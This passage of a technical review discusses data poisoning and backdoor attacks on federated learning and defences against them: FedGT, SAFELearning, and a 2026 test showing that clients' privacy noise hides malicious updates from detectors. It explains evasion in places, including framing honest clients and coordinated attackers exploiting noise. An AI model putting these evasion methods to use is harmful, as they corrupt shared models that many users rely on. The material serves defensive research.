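| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 38.4% (78.1%) | 25.2% (79.7%) | 18.6% (79.5%) | 5.3% (76.5%) | 3.7% (80.5%) |
| Skin lesions | 5 | 38.7% (60.3%) | 38.5% (61.7%) | 22.7% (61.4%) | 17.7% (54.9%) | 20.0% (61.0%) |

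The count rule worked well against three attackers on CIFAR-10 but much less well against five, when more contaminated groups made the number of attackers harder to estimate. Its success rate was 18.6%, with a standard deviation of eight points between runs. The threshold rule stopped the attack with five attackers, but it expelled so many honest clients that the model was less accurate than with no defence.

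Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, did better than FedGT on MNIST when there were three or more attackers, but only slightly better than the threshold rule. It did poorly on CIFAR-10 and skin lesions, even though Xhemrishi and colleagues gave it the true number of attackers. With 30 clients, six of them malicious, the threshold rule stopped label flipping almost as well as removing all the attackers would have.

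FedGT also needs less communication than the geometric median. Its single test round uses about twice as much as a round of ordinary secure aggregation, while the geometric median uses three times as much in every round. Over 30 rounds, FedGT uses as much communication as about 31 ordinary rounds, and the geometric median uses as much as 90.

### Attacks on every class and changing labels

In a second attack, malicious clients shifted every label to the next class to lower the model's overall accuracy. With five attackers on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 49% without a defence. It was 79% with the geometric median, 77% with the threshold rule and 72% with the count rule. The geometric median does well here because the malicious models are far from the honest ones and so have little influence on it. Multi-Krum worked with up to four attackers but failed badly with five.

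Xhemrishi and colleagues also tried an attack in which malicious clients relabelled their images of the attacked class in every round of training. If the model classified an image correctly, they labelled it with the class the model ranked second. Otherwise, they used the model's incorrect prediction as the label. Both FedGT rules protected the attacked class better than Multi-Krum and the geometric median on CIFAR-10 and the skin lesion dataset, while Multi-Krum was generally best on MNIST.

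### How many clients FedGT misjudges

Xhemrishi and colleagues summarise detection errors by averaging the rate of missed attackers and the rate of wrongly expelled clients. Both rates are shares of all clients, so doubling the average gives the share of clients that FedGT misjudged.

For label flipping, the average with the count rule was between 8.1% and 8.8%, depending on the dataset, so the server misjudged about 17% of clients, or two to three out of 15. With the threshold rule, the average was 10.5% on MNIST, 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 19.8% on skin lesions, where the server misjudged about six of the 15 clients. The averages were lower for the attack on every class, at 6% to 7% with the count rule and 9% to 12% with the threshold rule.

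These figures are less impressive than they look. If the average covers runs with one to five attackers, a server that expelled nobody would score 10%, because it would misjudge three of 15 clients on average. The lower attack success rates are better evidence that FedGT works.

### Honest clients with unusual data

In most tests on skin lesions, FedGT reduced attack success more than removing exactly the malicious clients did. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT also expelled some honest clients whose data was so unusual that it biased the model towards certain diagnoses. In a test with no malicious clients, where the count rule could expel only honest ones, it reduced the share of melanomas that the model misclassified as moles from 25.9% to 16.1%.

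That helped in this case, but whether it helps depends on which errors the server measures. In the earlier example of eight hospitals, groups that include a rare-disease centre might perform worse on ordinary records, so the server could expel the centres. If the server instead gave every diagnosis equal weight, groups without a centre might perform worse because their models never learn to recognise the disease, and the server could expel ordinary hospitals. FedGT treats a difference in performance as evidence of poisoning, although honest differences in data may be the cause.

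On CIFAR-10 with uneven labels (α between 0.4 and 1), the threshold rule still had the lowest attack success of the defences when three or five clients were malicious. But the gap between FedGT and removing all the attackers was larger than with even labels. Xhemrishi and colleagues attribute this to their test's assumption that honest clients behave alike.

### Hidden random groups in SAFELearning

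*FedGT* allows the server to publish the assignment matrix, so clients may know who is in each group. *SAFELearning*, which Zhang, Li, Yu and Makaya first described in 2021, instead uses a joint protocol to assign clients to random subgroups in each round without revealing the membership to the clients or the server. Like ClusterGuard's lottery, this prevents a curious server from isolating one client among accomplices. It also prevents attackers from coordinating their updates by subgroup.

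The server looks for subgroups whose sums are unusually large. Attackers have to scale up their updates to replace the global model, so a subgroup with more attackers generally has a larger sum. Attackers could avoid detection if each subgroup had the same number of them, but that is unlikely when subgroups are chosen at random. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and there are ten subgroups of ten, the chance that each subgroup has exactly one attacker is about 0.06%. The server sees only the leading digits of each sum to protect privacy, which is enough to compare sizes.

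*SAFELearning* (journal version 2023) detects contaminated subgroups from the statistical distribution of their sums. It does not identify individual clients, so rejecting a subgroup also discards its honest members' contributions for that round. Those members can contribute again in the next round, when new subgroups are formed, but an honest client that FedGT expels is excluded for the rest of training.

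In tests with backdoors on CIFAR-10, *SAFELearning* reduced attack success to 0% in most cases when there were relatively few attackers. The method relies on attackers scaling up their updates, which produces large sums it can detect. The paper's preliminary experiments suggested that even attackers who spread a backdoor over many rounds need some minimum scaling, but the method would miss an attacker who could succeed without it.

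### Testing in every round

A server can also learn more by regrouping clients over time. *SMTFL* (2025) gives all members of a group the same score, based on how their summed gradient affects the model. It can split a suspicious group's members across different groups in later rounds to find which one is malicious.

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025) extends FedGT in a similar way and combines its groups with Quality Inference, which scores clients' contributions. The combined method compares the groups with one another and with those of neighbouring rounds. A client gains a point when its group improves the model more than another group does, and loses a point when its group improves the model less or not at all. The server then clusters the total scores to separate honest clients from malicious ones.

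They tested the attack that shifts every label, with 15 clients over 20 rounds. The table shows F1 scores with five malicious clients. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of flagged clients that are malicious. A perfect score is 1.

| Data | FedGT, best single round | FedGT, many rounds | Combined method | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
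| CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

A single round of FedGT scored below 0.50 on both uneven datasets, worse than a server that simply flagged all 15 clients. Repeating the test solved the problem on even data but only partly on uneven data. The combined method did much better on uneven data, perhaps because it keeps a running score instead of reducing each group to a yes or no. It even outperformed cosine similarity, which normally requires access to each client's update.

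The combined method also ranked clients by data quality more accurately than FedGT. Xhemrishi and colleagues gave each client a different share of wrong labels and compared the resulting order with each method's scores. On evenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, the rank correlation was 0.94 for the combined method and 0.76 for FedGT. On skin lesions, it was 0.68 for the combined method and 0.30 for FedGT.

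Repeating the test over several rounds reduces privacy. Using the same groups in every round did not improve FedGT, so the server has to change them. Two rounds with different sets of eight groups give it 16 sums for 15 clients, which could be enough to solve for every client's model if the models stayed the same. As training converges, each client's model barely changes between rounds, so the protection may weaken. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave the design of safer groups to future work.

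### Attackers who know about the test

If clients are tested only once, a malicious client can behave honestly until the test is over. Clients know when the test takes place because they have to send their models to groups instead of to one common sum. FedGT's threat model largely excludes this behaviour by assuming that attackers poison their data before training and do not change it afterwards, which Xhemrishi and colleagues consider the most realistic threat among large organisations. The changing-label attack they tested was active in every round, including the test round.

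Attackers who know the groups could also frame an honest client. If clients 1 and 4 in the seven-client example are malicious and client 5 is honest, the decoder gives client 5 a 92% probability of being malicious. The server would probably expel client 5 and keep both attackers. The attackers would only need to poison their data and hold the right places in the matrix, without controlling their software or timing their attack. Assigning places at random would make the framing harder to plan, but it could still happen by chance.

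FedGT's decoder also becomes impractical with many clients, because each additional group doubles the number of combinations it has to track. There are 4,096 combinations with 12 groups and about 10³⁰ with 100. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest approximate decoding for larger systems but do not test it. Phones pose another problem because only a small share of them take part in each round. Xhemrishi and colleagues tried treating each round's clients as one group and decoding the results after many rounds. The sums then came from different stages of training, and FedGT gave no meaningful results even with an adjustment for the expected rate of improvement.

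## Detection when every client adds privacy noise: a 2026 test of six defences

FedGT hides clients' models by adding them together. Clients can instead add random noise to their own updates, as Auror's clients did. The server can still compare clients, but less reliably as the noise grows. Shen and colleagues didn't report Auror's noise level, so we can't tell from their results how much noise a detector tolerates. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six backdoor defences with every honest client adding noise for differential privacy.

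### How noise hides similarity

Suppose two clients hold updates a and b with d entries each. They add independent noise vectors m and n, whose entries have a standard deviation of σ. The inner product of what they submit is

$$(a+m)\cdot(b+n) = a\cdot b + a\cdot n + m\cdot b + m\cdot n$$

The server wants to know a·b. If both updates have length L, the two middle terms each have a standard deviation of σL. The last term adds up d products of random numbers. Each product has a standard deviation of σ², so their sum has one of σ²√d, and for large models this is the main source of error. Since a·b is at most L², the server can no longer compare the two clients once

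$$\sigma^2\sqrt{d} \approx L^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sigma \approx \frac{L}{d^{1/4}}$$

Noise also makes every update longer, from L to about √(L² + σ²d), which pulls cosine similarities towards 0. With 100,000 parameters and updates of length 1, two clients with identical updates would look like this:

| Noise σ | Error in the inner product (true value 1) | Length of each noisy update | Typical cosine similarity | Error in the cosine similarity |
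|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.3 | 0.091 | 0.003 |
| 0.056 | 1 | 17.7 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

At σ = 0.01, the similarity has fallen from 1 to 0.09 but is still about 30 times the error, so a server could tell identical updates from unrelated ones if it adjusted its threshold. At σ = 0.1, the error is three times the similarity, and no threshold would help. Larger models reach the limit, where the error equals the similarity, with less noise. The limit is about σ = 0.018 with ten million parameters, instead of 0.056.

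Li and colleagues measured the same effect in real updates. Without noise, malicious clients were clearly more similar to each other than to honest clients. When every client added noise, the cosine similarities of all pairs were close to 0, and the distances between clients were large and overlapped.

### Why the backdoor survives averaging

Noise can hide a malicious update from a detector without removing its effect on the model. Suppose six of 30 clients push the model by 1 in the same harmful direction, and every client adds noise with σ = 0.1. The average update moves the model by 0.2 in that direction. Averaging reduces the noise along that direction to a standard deviation of 0.1/√30, or about 0.018, so the push is about 11 times as large as the noise.

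The noise in the average has a total length of 5.8, but it is spread over 100,000 directions, most of which have little to do with the backdoor. A comparison of two clients includes the noise from all of them. Repetition also strengthens the backdoor relative to the noise. If the clients pushed the same way for 100 rounds, their pushes would add up to 20, while the noise in that direction would grow to only 0.18.

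The server must find the harmful direction using only the clients' noisy updates. If it already knew the direction, it could check each client against it with an error of just 0.1.

### The six defences

Li and colleagues simulated 120 clients, of which 30 took part in each round. Honest clients used DP-SGD, the training method of Abadi and colleagues, which clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. In most tests, 20% of the participants were malicious. In the image tests, the malicious participants pasted a white square onto half of their images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice.

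The server used one of six defences:

- Multi-Krum keeps the updates that are closest to their nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues gave it the true number of malicious clients.
- FLAME keeps the main cluster of updates by cosine distance, then clips them and adds noise to the average.
- *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) treats a model's parameters as a signal and splits it into slow and fast variations, called low and high frequencies. It clusters the clients by their low frequencies and keeps the largest cluster.
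- MESAS, from *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, describes each client's model by six numbers, including its distance from the global model and its largest change to any parameter. If statistical tests find one of these numbers suspiciously distributed, MESAS splits the clients into two clusters, removes the smaller one and repeats the tests.
- *DeepSight* (Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses the last layer and the model's predictions on random inputs to estimate what labels a client trained on. It looks for clients whose data concentrate on few labels.
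- *FLShield* (Kabir, Song and colleagues, 2023) blends similar updates into test models and asks clients to try these on their own data. It keeps the updates behind the better half of the test models.

These defences had done well in their inventors' tests. Fereidooni and colleagues, for example, report that FreqFed reduced backdoors on CIFAR-10 to about the level of an unattacked model, even when clients had no labels in common. But honest clients did not add strong noise in the inventors' main tests.

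### Attackers who add the noise and attackers who skip it

A malicious client can add the required noise like everyone else, or it can skip DP-SGD and submit its poisoned update as it is. Li and colleagues tested both on MNIST with six malicious clients per round and ε = 5. The data was uneven, with one digit making up about half of each client's images. The retention rates show what share of malicious and honest updates each defence kept:

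| Defence | Noise skipped: attack success | Noise skipped: malicious / honest kept | Noise added: attack success | Noise added: malicious / honest kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 97% | – |
| DeepSight | 11% | 4% / 100% | 96% | 100% / 100% |
| Multi-Krum | 100% | 98% / 42% | 77% | 36% / 57% |
| FLAME | 11% | 2% / 70% | 69% | 37% / 59% |
| MESAS | 100% | 89% / 95% | 80% | 88% / 78% |
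| FreqFed | 100% | 98% / 42% | 12% | 7% / 69% |
| FLShield | 92% | 45% / 44% | 82% | 37% / 40% |

An attack success rate of 11% is about what guessing among ten digits would give. DeepSight and FLAME therefore stopped only the attackers who skipped the noise. FreqFed stopped only those who added it, and the other three defences stopped neither group.

Li and colleagues conclude that noise masks malicious updates and so undermines existing defences. Their results fit this conclusion for DeepSight and FLAME, but not for FreqFed. An attacker who doesn't know which defence the server uses would also struggle to choose between the two strategies, since each fails completely against at least one defence.

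### Why the defences differ

Multi-Krum kept nearly every noise-free update because these updates are closer to everyone else's than honest updates are to one another. In the example with 100,000 parameters and σ = 0.1, two honest clients are about 44.7 apart because both add noise. An honest client and a noise-free attacker are only 31.6 apart, and two attackers sending the same update are 0 apart. With 30 clients, six of them attackers, Multi-Krum adds up each client's distances to its 22 nearest neighbours. The total is about 540 for an attacker and 900 for an honest client, so Multi-Krum ranks all six attackers first. Qi, Wang and Huang had already warned in *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) that noise turns honest clients into outliers and leaves poisoned updates in the centre.

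FreqFed can make the same mistake, because updates without noise form the densest group. Its success against attackers who add noise may come from its use of low frequencies. Independent noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, whereas Fereidooni and colleagues say that most of a model's signal is in the low ones. In their pseudocode, FreqFed keeps roughly an eighth of the frequencies. This keeps most of the signal but reduces the error in an inner product by a factor of √8, for example from 1 to 0.35 at σ = 0.056.

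It is less clear why FLAME rejected the noise-free attackers that FreqFed kept. Both use cosine distance and HDBSCAN, and both kept 16 or 17 of the 30 updates. FLAME compares all parameters while FreqFed compares only the low frequencies, but Li and colleagues don't explain why that would reverse the result. Different HDBSCAN settings, such as the minimum cluster size, may also matter.

DeepSight's results follow more directly from its design. For each client, it adds up how much the weights leading to each label's output changed, then squares each total. It counts the labels whose squared total is at least a certain fraction of the client's largest. That fraction is a tenth for a dataset with ten labels. Rieger and colleagues treat a client as suspicious if its count is less than half the median across clients.

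Strong noise changes the weights of all ten outputs by similar amounts, so every client that adds it, malicious or not, gets a count close to ten. A client that skips the noise and fills half of its data with one label changes that label's weights far more than the others, so it stands out with a low count. The honest clients' noise therefore makes this client easier to detect. With only two labels the count can hardly vary, and DeepSight kept every update on a dataset of tweets labelled positive or negative.

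MESAS worked only against small groups of attackers. When attackers skipped the noise, it kept 6% of their updates with two attackers per round, 53% with four and 89% with six. One of its tests, which looks for values more than three standard deviations from the mean, may explain part of this. If a fraction f of the clients all have the same unusual value and the rest all have the same normal one, the unusual clients are √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations from the mean. With 30 clients, that distance is 3.7 for two attackers, 2.5 for four and 2 for six, so this test would catch only the group of two. MESAS has other tests without this limit, but they evidently didn't make up for it.

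FLShield kept malicious and honest updates at almost the same rate. The clients who test its blended models use ordinary images without the trigger, so a backdoored model can still score well on them. Noise also worsens the honest models. At ε = 1, FLShield reduced the model's accuracy to about 11%, no better than guessing.

### Noise level, uneven data and text

When the attackers added noise, FLAME kept more of their updates as the noise increased: 10% at ε = 10, 37% at ε = 5 and 41% at ε = 1. FreqFed also kept more malicious updates as the noise increased, from 7% at ε = 5 to 42% at ε = 1. DP-SGD needed about 4.2 times as much noise at ε = 1 as at ε = 5, which makes the error in an inner product about 18 times as large.

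At ε = 5, however, FLAME and FreqFed each kept only 2% of the noisy malicious updates when every client had the same mix of digits. FLAME failed at this noise level only when the mix varied between clients, because honest updates then differ more from one another. At ε = 1, Li and colleagues found that the defences could hardly tell noisy malicious updates from honest ones, even when every client had the same mix.

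The results differed again on tweets, where FLAME kept 1% of malicious updates and Multi-Krum and FreqFed kept about 97%, whether or not the attackers added noise. But these results are weak evidence about attack success, because the models classified only 55% to 65% of tweets correctly and guessing would achieve 50%. The attack success rate was still above 40% even after FLAME removed nearly all malicious updates.

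Noise strong enough for meaningful privacy can ruin a model even without an attack. Li and colleagues used ε = 20 for CIFAR-10 to keep the model useful. At ε = 0.5, which means more noise, its accuracy was 12% with no attackers and no defence.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Li and colleagues also tested coordinated attackers who used the privacy noise to avoid detection. Their success rate against the six defences averaged 90.3% across four datasets, compared with 57.5% for attackers who added ordinary noise and 51.9% for those who added none.

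They then looked for ways to stop the coordinated attackers, but each had a serious cost:

- Weaker noise helped some defences. Raising ε from 5 to 10 on MNIST reduced attack success from about 100% to between 11% and 14% with Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed, and accuracy stayed above 90%. It remained above 99% with the other three. The cost is privacy, since one record can then change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000 instead of 148.
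- Clipping gradients to a length of 1 instead of 10 also reduced the noise. Attack success fell to between 17% and 19% with the same three defences, but accuracy dropped from about 91% to between 59% and 67%.
- The server could drop some updates at random. This reduced attack success only slightly, and accuracy fell more.
- The server could add its own noise after averaging. This reduced attack success from 99.9% to 42.5%, but also cut accuracy from 88% to 11%, because the server's noise came on top of the noise from honest clients.
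- A strict deadline could exclude attackers, who need time to coordinate. Li and colleagues estimate that an honest client would need about 5.9 seconds for a round and a coordinated attacker 6.7 seconds. A limit of six seconds would separate them only if all clients had equally fast computers and connections. Otherwise, it would exclude honest clients with slow devices.

Another idea, keeping the updates that the filters reject, wouldn't work reliably. It could help with one kind of uneven data, where Multi-Krum, FLAME and FreqFed kept a larger share of the coordinated attackers than of the honest clients. But this pattern disappeared when Li and colleagues divided the data differently, and the server can't see how the data is divided.

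Qi and colleagues designed a detector specifically for noisy updates, but it was not one of the six defences tested. The server averages the entries of each client's update and takes the absolute value of the result. In the example with 100,000 parameters and σ = 0.1, the noise in this average is only about 0.0003. The method targets attackers who skip the noise and scale up their updates to the length of the noisy ones, which also scales up the average. The server uses k-means to divide the clients into two clusters by this number and rejects the cluster with the higher average.

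With 100 clients, 15 of them malicious, the detector reduced attack success from at least 98% to under 3% on MNIST, FEMNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy was one to three points lower than when exactly the malicious clients were removed. In the same tests, attack success with CONTRA was at least 83% and accuracy was at most 10%.

However, the method may not detect an attacker who adds ordinary noise and doesn't scale up the update, because that attacker's average would be about the same as an honest client's. As in SRFed, the server also rejects one of the two clusters in every round, even if no client is malicious.

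### When noise does protect the model

Before this test, researchers had mostly presented noise as a protection against backdoors. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) found that clipping considerably limited the known attacks, and that adding a little noise to the model helped further. Dao and colleagues still listed server noise and client noise among backdoor defences in their 2025 benchmark.

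*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) compares noise added by clients with noise added by the server. In one test on handwritten characters, 24 of 2,400 clients took part in each round, and one of the 24 was malicious. The attack success rate was 88% without a defence, 10% when all clients added noise with ε = 3, and 6% when the server added noise after averaging.

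Accuracy fell from about 90% to below 70% with client noise and to 78% with server noise, though Naseri and colleagues describe the loss as limited. Clipping updates to a length of 3, without noise, held attack success to 7% and kept accuracy at about 90%. In this test, clipping alone gave much the same protection as adding noise, with far less loss of accuracy.

Li and colleagues' results confirm that noise can weaken a backdoor when there are few attackers or the noise is strong. With no other defence and ε = 5, noise reduced the success rate of two attackers per round from 89% to 41%, but that of six attackers only from 100% to 97%. With stronger noise (ε = 1), the success rate of six attackers fell to 77%. It fell from 99% to 28% for Neurotoxin, an attack that concentrates on parameters honest clients rarely change. A weakened attack can still go undetected, so these figures are consistent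 with the finding that noise hides attackers from detectors.

Client noise also protects the model only if attackers add it too. Naseri and colleagues found that when only honest clients added noise, the attack was more successful than with no noise at all. Qi and colleagues found a smaller effect with 15% malicious clients, since most of the noise still came from honest ones. On MNIST, ordinary attackers succeeded 15% of the time if they added noise and 17% if they didn't. The scaled-up attack that their detector targets raised the success rate to nearly 100%. On CIFAR-10, it also reduced the model's accuracy to 10%, which would be obvious from a few test images on the server.

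Attackers can't avoid noise that the server adds after averaging. As with FLAME, this noise leaves individual updates visible to the server, which helps detection but not privacy. It also has to be strong to stop attacks on its own. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* found that clipping and server noise strong enough to stop the attack also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. In tests of MESAS with nine of 20 clients malicious, clipping and server noise raised attack success from 43% to 61%.

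Differential privacy also limits how much a few poisoned records can change the model, which is the argument behind FLAME's noise. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) turns this into guarantees that hold for a limited number of malicious clients or records. More privacy strengthened the guarantee that limits the attack's overall effect, but not always the guarantee that a given prediction stays the same, because noise also makes the model less accurate.

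In Li and colleagues' test, each malicious client poisoned far too many records for a single-record privacy guarantee to be useful. Each client held about 500 MNIST images, and a malicious client poisoned about 250 of them. An ε of 5 for one record becomes 1,250 for 250 records, which puts almost no limit on how much the poisoned images can change the model. If the client skips the noise, the guarantee doesn't apply to its update.
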